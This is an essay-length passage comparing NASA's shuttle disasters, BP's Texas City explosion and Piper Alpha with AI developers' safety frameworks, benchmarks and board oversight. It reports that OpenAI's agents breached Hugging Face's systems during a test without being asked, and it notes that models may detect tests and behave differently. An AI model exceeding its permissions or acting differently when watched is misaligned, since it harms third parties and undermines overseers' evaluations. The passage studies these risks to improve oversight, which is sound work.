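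Thiokol also argued its case badly. Its engineers discussed flights with damaged rings but did not compare them with the undamaged flights. One flight with damage had launched at 75 °F, so temperature seemed to make little difference. The Presidential Commission's table shows damage or heating in the joints between segments on all four flights below 65 °F, but on only three of the nineteen warmer flights whose boosters NASA recovered. The higher test pressure does not explain this, because among the fifteen flights with that pressure, all four cold ones had trouble and only two of the eleven warm ones did. If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 1% chance that all four cold flights would be among the six with trouble.

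### Rule-following or a knowing gamble

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) argues that managers mostly followed NASA's rules, which allowed waivers, and that following them led to the disaster. Vaughan had expected to find misconduct when she began her years of work on the records and interviews. Each time an O-ring came back burned, engineers analysed it, found a reason why the damage was tolerable, and took that reason through a formal review. The shuttle then flew safely, which seemed to confirm the analysis, and engineers used the damage they had just accepted as the baseline for judging the next flight. On the night before the launch, managers demanded hard numbers from Thiokol because NASA always required them.

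Testimony from Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest against the launch, supports this account. Even he had accepted damaged rings until the forecast arrived. He told the inquiry that bench tests had shown the rings keeping contact with the metal for the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, and that this had been his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal conditions.

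The rival view is that managers took the risk knowingly. Barkett and colleagues call this by its established name, the "amoral calculator" model, in which decision-makers break a safety norm if they judge that the gains outweigh the drawbacks. The Presidential Commission was closer to this view than Vaughan was. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises the commission as finding that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous, failed to tell senior officials, and so failed to prevent a predictable accident. Mulloy testified that he had told everyone about the O-rings, but the papers from the final chain of reviews, a stack several inches thick, did not mention them.

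"Knew or should have known" covers two faults, and the evidence is much better for the second. Nobody has found that a manager expected the joint to fail and launched anyway, and losing a shuttle would certainly have wrecked the schedule the managers were protecting. But Vaughan's account explains the years of erosion better than it explains the evening before the launch. Reinartz had a specific warning and a colleague's advice to pass it on, and no rule obliged him to keep it to himself. An inquiry can accept that a culture made the risk look ordinary and still hold one person responsible for withholding information from the people who had to decide.

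### Columbia

NASA redesigned the joint, set up a safety office at headquarters, and flew 87 missions without losing a shuttle. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after *Columbia* lifted off, a piece of insulating foam broke away from the fuel tank and hit the left wing. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas got in through the wing's damaged edge, and *Columbia* broke up, killing all seven crew members.

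The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that August, with Vaughan's help on a chapter comparing the two accidents. It found that NASA had come to accept foam loss much as it had accepted O-ring damage before Challenger. NASA required that the tank not shed debris that could hit the shuttle, but foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights for which the board had usable pictures. Managers had come to see the damage as something to repair between flights. In October 2002, a large piece of foam from the same part of the tank as the piece that later struck Columbia hit a booster, and NASA launched twice more before finishing its investigation.

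The burden of proof was again reversed. While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing, but managers did not follow through on any of these attempts. Managers wanted evidence of serious damage before they would ask for pictures, but engineers needed the pictures to get that evidence. NASA was also working to a February 2004 deadline for a major stage of the International Space Station.

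The new safety office had made little difference, because the shuttle programme paid for much of the safety work meant to check it. The board recommended an independent technical authority, with a budget from headquarters and no responsibility for schedule or cost. It would control the technical requirements, decide what counted as an anomaly, and rule on every waiver, which would have prevented Mulloy from waiving a constraint on his own rocket.

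The board's models included SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for certifying submarine hulls. *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft engineer, points out that the Navy has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since the programme began in 1963. The *Scorpion*, lost in 1968, had gone to sea uncertified because of schedule pressure. This record is encouraging, but hull integrity is a well-understood problem, which makes it easier for an independent expert to say no.

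### What a safe record can prove

By January 1986 the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Presidential Commission on the Challenger accident, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100.

If every flight has the same chance *p* of a loss, and flights do not affect one another, the chance of 24 safe flights is (1 − *p*)<sup>24</sup>. The usual 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which 24 safe flights would occur only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)<sup>24</sup> = 0.05 gives *p* = 0.117, or about 12% per flight.

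| Chance of loss per flight | Chance of 24 flights without a loss |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 99.98% |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 79% |
| 1 in 67.5 (the final record, 2 losses in 135 flights) | 70% |
| about 12% | 5% |

The record therefore fit the managers' estimate and roughly fit the engineers' as well. To support the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss. At its 1985 rate of nine launches a year, that would have taken some 33,000 years. The same arithmetic limits what anyone can conclude about the reforms after *Columbia*. The shuttle flew 22 more times without a loss before it retired, which puts an upper bound of about 13% on the risk of loss per flight.

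The calculation is also too favorable to NASA, because it assumes that all the flights were alike. Only four had launched with joints below 65 °F, and none below 53 °F, whereas *Challenger*'s were at 31 °F on its final launch.

A run of uneventful AI releases is even weaker evidence of safety. A developer that has released 24 models without a disaster has tried 24 different systems once each, and the next model will be different again. The early models may also have been harmless because they were weak. A model that cannot find security flaws will not break out of a test environment, whatever tendencies it has picked up in training, so its good behaviour is little evidence of how a successor that can find them will behave.

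Experience with a single model after release is better evidence, but it is weaker than the large number of conversations makes it seem. A million conversations without serious harm give an upper bound of about three harmful ones per million. If users have ten million conversations with the model each day, up to about thirty of them could still be harmful. The bound also applies only while people keep using the model in the same ways, and malicious users look for new ways to misuse it.

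### Four mechanisms at AI companies

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers are drifting as NASA did. They identify four mechanisms behind the *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

The first mechanism is production pressure. Companies race one another, and the United States races China, so people who want to delay a release must win an argument against those who want to go ahead. The second is false assurance from success, in which a company treats good test scores and a release without incident as proof that both the model and the tests are sound. The third is what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, in which an ordinary division of labour keeps information from the people who need it. Safety researchers may find a problem that the executives who decide on a release never hear about. The fourth is the erosion of independent oversight. Developers write their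 own safety policies, run the tests and judge the results, and much of the expertise needed to check them exists only inside the companies.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Barkett and colleagues support their claim that the burden of proof has shifted by citing general works on AI races, the oldest from 2014, and no records of an actual release decision. "Erosion" is also an odd word for oversight that AI companies have never had. They started with less oversight than Boeing's regulator provided, so they have more to build.

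Safety researchers have resigned, companies have rewritten their policies, and models have done well in tests and then behaved in worrying ways in use. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that all of this fits normalisation, but also fits organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. They propose telling the two apart by studying how safety frameworks change. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new information about safety, and the thresholds for dangerous capabilities should become more precise or stricter. If deviance is becoming normal, revisions should follow what competitors do, and the language should become more permissive.

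### Testing the safety frameworks

OpenAI revised its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, on 15 April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. It had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gave other reasons for the revision, such as a sharper focus on the most important risks and clearer guidance for staff. OpenAI also promised to announce any such relaxation publicly and to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Even so, Barkett and colleagues expect normalisation to produce rules of this kind, which loosen in response to a rival's release.

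Anthropic's rewrite of 24 February 2026 is an even clearer case. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original version required a pause if the company could not put those safeguards in place in time. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to carry out the industry-wide measures alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

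Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy as the product of more than two years' experience. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that it broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. Under Barkett and colleagues' proposed test, the rewrite counts as following competitors, although Anthropic was anticipating their behaviour rather than responding to a particular release. The rewrite also added duties, including publishing reports on the risks of Anthropic's models, with outside review in some circumstances. The test offers no way to weigh a weaker promise against better disclosure.

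The latest version fits neither prediction. It took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Under one change, Anthropic would not consider the threshold for AI that automates AI research crossed if AI tools were speeding up the work dramatically but other factors kept the overall pace of progress from rising. Under another, complete risk reports must now go to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. A third requires the company to disclose when it has removed material from the public version. Anthropic gives internal discussion, confidentiality and the company's growth as its reasons.

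An older revision looks more like the O-ring record than any of these. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months (Anthropic, 2026). It also admitted that some evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish the safety buffer its policy called for, and the new policy dropped the specific figure. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. In both cases the company changed a requirement it had failed to meet. It may have been right to do so, since it said the short interval had led to rushed testing. It also published the lapses, whereas NASA's senior managers never heard about the six waivers. But the revision involved neither a rival nor a new hazard, so the test would miss it.

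Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in response to safety events: its models had breached another company's systems and come close to the framework's highest threshold for hacking ability. Under the test, this would count as learning. Whether that is right depends on the new text, because a company that rewrites a limit just as it reaches it may be about to move it. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but the framework to codify this was still in preparation. OpenAI (2026) also published a separate governance framework in May, but did so to show how it meets new laws in California and the EU.

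The test would work better if it also covered when a company relaxes a rule. NASA waived its requirement for a backup a week before a launch that depended on the waiver. On 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic first applied its stricter security standard to a model, it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that the standard had to protect against. Its stated reason was that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk. That may be true, but a company should have to defend such a change to someone who does not need the release to go ahead.

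The companies' actions can also be stricter than what they write. In August 2026 OpenAI had its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety measures could keep up. NASA never grounded the shuttle over the O-rings before it lost *Challenger*, so these pauses are evidence against a simple story of drift.

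The companies still lack the independent authority that the *Columbia* board recommended. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it, and the company's board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest. Since April 2026, the trust has had the power to demand outside review of a risk report, and the reviewers have needed its approval. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide. At both companies, people responsible for schedule and revenue can still propose or approve exceptions to the safety rules.

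## Texas City: what boards measure and what they miss

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at the oil company BP's largest refinery, in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. Eight months earlier, the refinery's managers had told a visiting senior executive that its injury rate was the "best ever". That may well have been true. BP had worked hard to prevent falls, burns and vehicle accidents, and it took its success as a sign that the refinery was safe.

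### An overfilled tower

According to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the final report of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation, the accident happened as workers were restarting part of the refinery after a month of maintenance. Operators pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The tower's level gauge covered only the bottom 9 feet. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid stood at 158 feet, but the control room display showed 7.9 feet. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound.

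Liquid spilled over the top into a pipe that ran down the outside of the tower, and its weight forced open three relief valves. For six minutes the valves discharged into a disposal system designed in the 1950s, which vented straight into the air instead of to a flare that would have burned the vapour safely. Liquid shot out of the stack, evaporated and formed a cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. All 15 people killed were contractors working in or around temporary trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the disposal drum.

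According to EHS Today's *BP* (2005), BP's own investigation stressed that staff had failed to follow procedures. The staff did break procedures, but earlier crews had too. In the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's startups, and in nearly half it had stayed there for over an hour. The operators had probably worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. Flammable material had escaped from the same stack eight times before, and the refinery had investigated only two of those releases as safety incidents. In 2002 engineers proposed connecting the stack to a flare, but BP chose a cheaper option.

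### Budget cuts and a good injury rate

The refinery had been declining for years. Between 1992 and 1999, its fixed costs fell by 52% and its maintenance spending by 41%. Its owner, Amoco, merged with BP at the start of 1999, and BP's chief executive then asked every business unit to cut its cash costs by at least 25%. The head of one BP refinery thought this was unsafe and refused to make the full cut, but Texas City came close to the target.

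An internal study in 2002 found more than 80 leaks of oil or gas in two years and a risk of a major accident. A follow-up attributed the problems to the maintenance cuts. Texas City spent 33% more on maintenance in 2003 and 2004, but much of the increase went to breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. The refinery had just made more than $1 billion in profit, the most of any in the company, when BP's refining executives called for another 25% cut late in 2004. The site's manager objected and got less than half of it restored.

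Several of the refinery's own figures showed the danger, but they had little effect on anyone's pay.

| Measure | Trend | Part of the site's bonus formula? |
|---|---|---|
| Injury rate | "best ever" in July 2004 | Yes, the only safety measure in 2003–2004 |
| Leaks per year | 399 in 2002, 607 in 2004 | No |
| Promised process-safety fixes completed | 95% in 2002, 79% in 2004 | Not after 2003 |

Three workers died at BP's Texas City refinery in 2004, and a ruptured pipe caused a fire that cost $30 million. The deaths hardly affected the injury rate, because BP counted a death the same as any other injury. Refining executives considered intervening but decided against it because the injury rate had improved.

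In January 2005, consultants who had surveyed 1,080 employees at the Texas City refinery reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Workers thought that managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about explosions. The site's safety plan on 15 March included a warning that someone would probably be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months. On 17 March, six days before the explosion, the site's manager told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever", and thanked them for work that had persuaded an executive to raise everyone's bonus.

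The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates. In the 20 years before the explosion, it carried out one planned process-safety inspection at Texas City.

### Leading and lagging indicators

Injury rates are a poor guide to the risk of explosions because injuries and explosions have different causes. A worker can avoid many injuries by wearing a harness or watching for traffic, but the contractors in the trailers could do nothing about a faulty gauge in a tower they didn't work on. Process safety depends on many controls like that gauge, and all of them can deteriorate while the injury rate improves.

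Counting disasters doesn't work either, because they are too rare. A refinery that has a major explosion once every 50 years on average has a 98% chance of getting through any given year without one. If cost cuts double the risk, the chance is still 96%, so a manager will almost certainly see no difference. Texas City had nine plant managers between 1997 and the inquiries, so most of them could put off repairs and leave before anything happened.

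Companies therefore need measures that change sooner. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, distinguished two kinds of indicator. Lagging indicators count failures that have already happened, such as leaks or alarms that did not sound. Leading indicators show whether safeguards are in working order, for example by counting overdue safety inspections. The panel wanted BP to use both, as Britain's safety regulator recommended.

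Frequent small failures are more informative than rare large ones. If leaks occurred at random and at a steady rate, two yearly counts of around 500 would seldom differ by more than about 60, but at Texas City they differed by 208. Better reporting can also raise the count, so managers need other evidence before concluding that a plant is deteriorating, and the managers at Texas City had plenty of it.

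Leading indicators can also mislead, because staff can improve them on paper. On the day of the explosion, staff ticked off critical steps in the startup procedure without completing them, so an indicator based on that paperwork would have shown excellent compliance.

Bonuses make the choice of indicator matter more. At Texas City, cost measures made up half of the site's bonus score and safety 10%. The Baker Panel reports that safety typically counted for 30% across BP's American refineries, but a larger share tied to the injury rate would only have strengthened the wrong incentive. The site's process safety manager noticed that staff had completed fewer of the promised fixes since 2003, when completing them stopped counting toward bonuses. This is one manager's observation, but it suggests that staff responded to what BP paid for. BP could have rewarded those fixes, as long as someone checked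 that the work had actually been done.

### What the panel asked of BP's board

The warnings became weaker as they passed up to BP's directors. Each refinery reported to the staff of a vice-president, who merged the reports before passing them on. The 2004 summary for the chief executive described "real advancements" in safety performance and left out the three deaths and three major accidents at Texas City. A board committee monitored safety, but it relied on information from management, and no director had a background in refining or process safety.

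BP set up the Baker Panel at the Chemical Safety Board's urging. The panel, which included Nancy Leveson, had no mandate to assign blame. It found serious weaknesses in process safety at all five of BP's American refineries. It could not establish whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money for safety, while the Chemical Safety Board concluded that cost-cutting had impaired safety at Texas City. Both findings can be true, because if head office cuts every budget by a quarter, safety work can suffer without anyone deciding to cut it.

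The panel asked the board to monitor process safety itself, using leading and lagging indicators, to hire an independent monitor for at least five years, and to report publicly on progress. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) added that BP should appoint a director with expertise in process safety.

BP had already started tracking several process-safety indicators at head office, created a new safety and operations function, and announced more money and staff for the refineries. Processing Magazine's *BP Acts on Advice of Safety Review Panel* (2007) reports that the company promised further measures after a fuller review.

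OSHA fined BP $21 million over the explosion, then the largest penalty in the agency's history. In the previous 20 years, OSHA had collected $77,860 from the site. In 2009 it proposed another $87 million in penalties, mostly because it found that BP had not fixed hazards it had agreed to fix. BP disputed this but paid $50.6 million in 2010, after its *Deepwater Horizon* disaster.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) links Texas City to a later fatal fire at the refinery in Toledo, Ohio, one of the five the Baker Panel had examined. AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025) notes that 25 of the agency's 26 recommendations after Texas City are now closed. The closure count is also a leading indicator, so it measures whether BP, regulators and industry bodies acted on the recommendations, not how much safer refineries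 became.

### Are benchmarks the injury rates of AI?

AI developers measure their models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks or questions. The warning by Kroll and colleagues against mistaking good scores for safety is part of a list of six "unlearned lessons" from past disasters. Organisations underestimate risks, reward growth more than caution, work in a permanent rush and discourage bad news. They also assume that safe components make a safe system, and they blame accidents on operators or users who often had no real power to prevent them. Texas City illustrates all of these except the assumption about components, since several components there were known to be broken.

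That assumption is the easiest to test against a real benchmark. HarmBench, released in 2024, contains 510 harmful behaviours, such as helping to make a weapon. It measures how often a model complies with requests for them, including requests that testers have disguised to get around the model's safeguards.

A model could refuse every openly harmful request and still be dangerous as part of a product. An attacker can split a harmful project into steps that look innocent separately, or plant instructions on a web page that the model will read while working for someone else. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without being asked to, so testing how well they refused harmful requests would not have revealed the danger. Kroll and colleagues are right that a good score on such a test does not make a system safe, though they accept that such tests are necessary for responsible design.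 A bad score is more informative, since a model that readily helps with weapons is a hazard in almost any product.

Defenders of testing can also reply that some tests are useful leading indicators. A test of whether a model can break into computer systems measures how much harm the model could do if its safeguards failed. If the score jumps, the developer learns before release that it needs stronger containment, much as a refinery needs stronger precautions when it stores more flammable liquid. This reply seems right for hazards that depend on a specific skill, but weaker for hazards that depend on how a model tends to behave, since the model may detect the test and behave differently.

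Capability tests can fail in the same way as the gauge at Texas City. Once models get nearly everything right, the score can hardly rise, however much more capable the next model is. A developer that keeps using the test will see steady scores while the hazard grows.

The closest equivalents to BP's leak counts would be figures from a developer's daily operations, such as how often its agents exceed their permissions and how many known security flaws remain unfixed after their deadline. These figures cover the whole system, including the staff, and would change long before a disaster.

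An indicator should also have a limit that requires action when it is exceeded. Kroll and colleagues describe the "error budget" that technology companies use to keep online services running. Leaders agree in advance how much failure a service may have, and if it exceeds that limit, engineers can hold back new features. Leaders can often overrule them, but this is deliberately difficult and requires a written review. A frontier developer could apply the same rule to incidents in which agents exceed their permissions. BP had no such rule for leaks, so its managers could watch the number rise for two years without having to act.

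### What AI companies' boards can see and stop

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the clearest power to stop a release. It belongs to the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. Under terms OpenAI settled with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025, the committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own risk limits. But it depends largely on OpenAI's leaders to brief it on test results. Those leaders can also overrule the staff Safety Advisory Group. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard of nine AI companies, the Future of Life Institute urges OpenAI to abolish the leaders' power to overrule the group.

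Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has less direct power over a release. It can choose a majority of the company's directors, but that is a slow way to stop a model. It has a better way to learn about risks, though, because it can demand an outside review of a risk report and doesn't have to rely on managers' accounts.

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, and councils of the company's own staff review its models. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body, if any, could halt a release independently of the executives. It recommends an executive risk officer and independent audits.

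BP's experience suggests that information matters at least as much as formal power. BP's board had the power to order repairs at Texas City or shut the refinery down, but its directors never saw a clear reason to. An AI company's board would be in a similar position if it received only a summary of test scores before each release. It should also see reports of individual incidents, including the embarrassing ones, and have at least one member with the expertise to question them.

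### What outside ratings can show

Outsiders can try to fill the gap. For the Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, seven experts graded the nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 out of 4.3, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). For governance and accountability, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−.

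Such an index is good at tracking what companies promise. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the reviewers' finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Anyone can check this by comparing old and new policies, and doing so regularly makes it harder for a company to drop a promise unnoticed.

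The grades are less reliable as a measure of safety because they partly reward disclosure. Five companies answered the survey for the first time for the previous edition, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). A company that starts answering can earn a better grade without becoming any safer. The averages also depend on the reviewers' judgement, since each reviewer decides how much weight to give the indicators. The institute campaigns for much stricter limits on AI, so it is not neutral, although that doesn't make its factual findings wrong.

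The reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it tested for a wider range of dangers and worked with a variety of outside testers. They considered evidence only up to 3 June 2026. The attack on Hugging Face, which began in one of OpenAI's own tests, came the next month. The reviewers could judge which tests OpenAI ran, but they could not inspect the computers it ran them on. To detect a weakness in those computers, they would need the kind of access that INPO's inspectors have to nuclear plants.

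## Piper Alpha: the law that made operators prove safety

A fire destroyed the North Sea platform Piper Alpha on 6 July 1988 and killed 167 people. The British government then introduced a rule that no company may run an oil or gas platform in British waters until a regulator has accepted its safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, the reverse of what happened on the night before *Challenger*'s launch.

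### The missing valve

Piper Alpha, a platform operated by the American company Occidental, stood about 110 miles from Aberdeen. It had two pumps for condensate, a flammable liquid that was mainly propane, with one pump normally running and the other on standby. Each had a relief valve to protect it from excess pressure, but SPE's *Process Safety* notes that the valves were in a different part of the platform. A worker beside a pump could not see whether its valve was in place.

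That day, staff took pump A out of service for work on its motor coupling. A maintenance crew also removed the pump's relief valve and almost certainly bolted a metal disc over the open pipe, but nobody tested the disc for leaks, according to Loss Prevention Bulletin. Each job had its own permit to work, a form used to authorise a job and warn everyone else what is out of use. The two permits did not refer to each other, and nobody mentioned the valve at the evening handover.

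Pump B stopped at about 9:45 p.m. The night shift knew the coupling job had not begun, so they tried to restart pump A. As little as 30 kilograms of condensate then escaped past the disc in thirty seconds and exploded. The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha* explains that the inquiry could call this only the most likely cause because little physical evidence remained and none of the platform's senior managers had survived.

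A leak that small need not have killed many people. But the platform's firewalls could withstand an oil fire but not a blast, so the explosion broke through them and started a large fire. Staff had switched the fire pumps to manual, as they routinely did when divers were in the water, and nobody could reach the controls. Two neighbouring platforms were slow to stop sending oil into the pipeline they shared with Piper Alpha. About twenty minutes after the explosion, the fire burst a high-pressure gas pipeline. Most of the victims died from smoke, many while waiting in the living quarters for instructions or a helicopter. AIChE's *Piper Alpha case history* reports that 165 of the 226 people aboard died, along with two rescuers.

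### An operator and a ministry at fault

Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, reported in November 1990 and blamed Occidental for much more than one bad handover. Its staff often ignored the rules for permits. A worker had died on the platform in September 1987 after similar failures, and Occidental had pleaded guilty to an offence over that death. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported that the pipes supplying the fire sprinklers had been a problem for years and that the company had not replaced them. Occidental accepted Cullen's recommendations but said it would not be constructive to answer his criticisms one by one. Prosecutors never charged the company over the 167 deaths.

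Cullen criticized the Department of Energy, which inspected offshore platforms, just as harshly. Its inspectors had visited Piper Alpha in June 1987 and June 1988, only weeks before the fire. They checked samples of the platform's equipment and paperwork, and their reports differed greatly from what witnesses told the inquiry. Cullen considered the visits too superficial to test the platform's safety. The department was also responsible for getting oil out of the North Sea, so it had a reason not to find problems that would stop production. A government committee had examined this arrangement in 1980 and kept it, over the objections of two trade unionists among its members.

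Besides better inspections, Cullen proposed that each operator study its own hazards and submit the results to the regulator, as nuclear plants already did and large onshore chemical plants had done since the 1980s. This was one of 106 recommendations, by The Press and Journal's count, and the government accepted them all. On 1 April 1991 it moved the department's offshore safety staff to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace regulator, where they formed the core of a larger division (Hansard, 1991).

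### Permission before operation

The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 took effect in May 1993. Platforms already in production were given more time, but as Hudson (1994) explained in *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators*, operating one without an approved case after November 1995 would be an offence. Strictly speaking, HSE "accepts" a case rather than approving it. It must be satisfied with the operator's account of how it will control the hazards, but it does not certify the platform as safe. If something goes wrong, the operator cannot shift its responsibility to HSE.

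*Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (Baily, 1996) describes the rules beneath the safety case as mostly goal-setting. For example, an operator must protect people from fire and explosion but can choose how. Because that freedom would be dangerous without checks, the law also requires verification. The operator lists the equipment that lives depend on, such as gas detectors and shut-off valves, and has independent specialists examine it throughout the platform's life. The operator chooses and pays these specialists, but they cannot be the people responsible for the equipment. The operator must also record any reservations they express and what it did about them.

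Workers on each platform elect safety representatives, whom the operator must consult when it prepares or revises the safety case. This gives HSE a second source of information about the platform. The representatives know whether crews follow the permit system, while a manager in Aberdeen may only believe that they do.

The operator must also keep the case up to date and get HSE's acceptance again before making any major change. Piper Alpha showed the danger of such changes, because Occidental had added gas-processing equipment to a platform laid out for oil, which put a new explosion hazard close to the control room. Under the 1992 regulations, operators resubmitted their cases every three years. New regulations, which CMS's *New Safety Case Regulations for the offshore oil and gas industry* dates to April 2006, replaced this with a thorough review at least every five years. In 2015 the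 government replaced the newer regulations in most British waters to apply an EU directive that followed the *Deepwater Horizon* disaster.

### From a list of hazards to an argument

An operator starts by describing the platform and how people will use it, then lists what could go wrong. For the process equipment, a team typically works through the plant pipe by pipe and asks what would happen if too much fluid flowed, too little, or if it flowed the wrong way. The list also covers blowouts, ship collisions and helicopter crashes. Occidental's engineers could have asked what would happen if someone started a pump without its relief valve, and then required a lock on the pump until the valve was back.

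Next, engineers estimate how often each accident might happen and how many people it could kill. They then explain why the safeguards are good enough. The table shows a simplified version of this analysis for one hazard on an imaginary platform.

| Part of the case | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Condensate leaks from a pump and catches fire |
| Claim | Everyone aboard can shelter until it is safe to leave |
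| Argument | Detectors trigger valves that cut off the fuel, and the shelter keeps out heat and smoke for longer than the remaining fuel can burn |
| Evidence | Timed tests of the valves, fire tests of the shelter's walls, records of past leaks, evacuation drills |

Laying the case out in this way shows an HSE assessor what to challenge. The assessor can ask whether anyone tested the valves under full pressure, whether the drills took place at night and, more seriously, whether fuel could still reach the fire after the valves had shut. Piper Alpha would have failed on the last question, because the gas pipelines connected to it held far more fuel than the platform did. Occidental's managers knew that a long fire fed by those pipelines would be catastrophic, but considered it too unlikely to plan for. Under the new regime, they would have had to defend that judgement to someone outside the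 company.

### How safe is safe enough

British law requires operators to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which need not be zero. The test comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about the death of a miner. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes the Court of Appeal's ruling that an owner must weigh a risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a measure only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

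Under HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a risk is intolerable if it gives a worker more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being killed each year, and broadly acceptable if the chance is below about 1 in 1,000,000. The ALARP test matters most between these limits. HSE also treats an accident that could kill 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years.

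Suppose that a fire on the imaginary platform could overwhelm the shelter and kill 50 people, that engineers expect such a fire once in 10,000 years, and that each worker's risk from all causes is 1 in 4,000 a year. Both risks are tolerable only if the operator has done everything reasonably practicable. An extra valve on the gas pipeline would make the fire five times rarer, or once in 50,000 years, and the platform will run for another 20 years. The expected number of deaths the valve would prevent is:

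50 × (1/10,000 − 1/50,000) × 20 = 0.08

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* values the prevention of one death at £1,336,800 in 2003 prices, so the valve's benefit is about £107,000, leaving aside injuries and discounting. To allow for "gross" disproportion, the operator multiplies this by a factor that grows with the risk. HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely in its example of a major explosion. A factor of 10 gives a spending ceiling of about £1.07 million.

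If the valve costs £700,000, the operator has to fit it. At £2.5 million, the valve costs 2.3 times the ceiling, but that may not be enough to justify refusing. HSE warns that the inputs to such calculations can be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and it does not find an excess smaller than that compelling unless the operator has already used cautious estimates. At £5 million, the operator would have a good argument for refusing, unless the valve was already standard good practice, which HSE does not let companies use calculations to avoid. If the oil left unproduced while the valve is fitted can still be produced afterwards, HSE counts mainly the cost of the delay, not the full value of the oil.

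This method can justify surprisingly little spending. HSE's worked example is a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. Eliminating the risk for 25 years would justify spending only about £93,000, because the estimated frequency of an explosion is once in 100,000 years. If the true frequency were once in 1,000 years, the justified spending would be about £9.3 million. The method is therefore only as reliable as the frequency estimate, which is usually the least certain number in the calculation for rare accidents.

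### Did the regime work?

No British platform has had a disaster like Piper Alpha since, but this is weaker evidence for the regulations than it sounds. British offshore production began in 1967, so the industry had one fire on that scale in its first 21 years. At that rate, there would still be about a 20% chance of no such fire in the 33 years since the regulations took effect.

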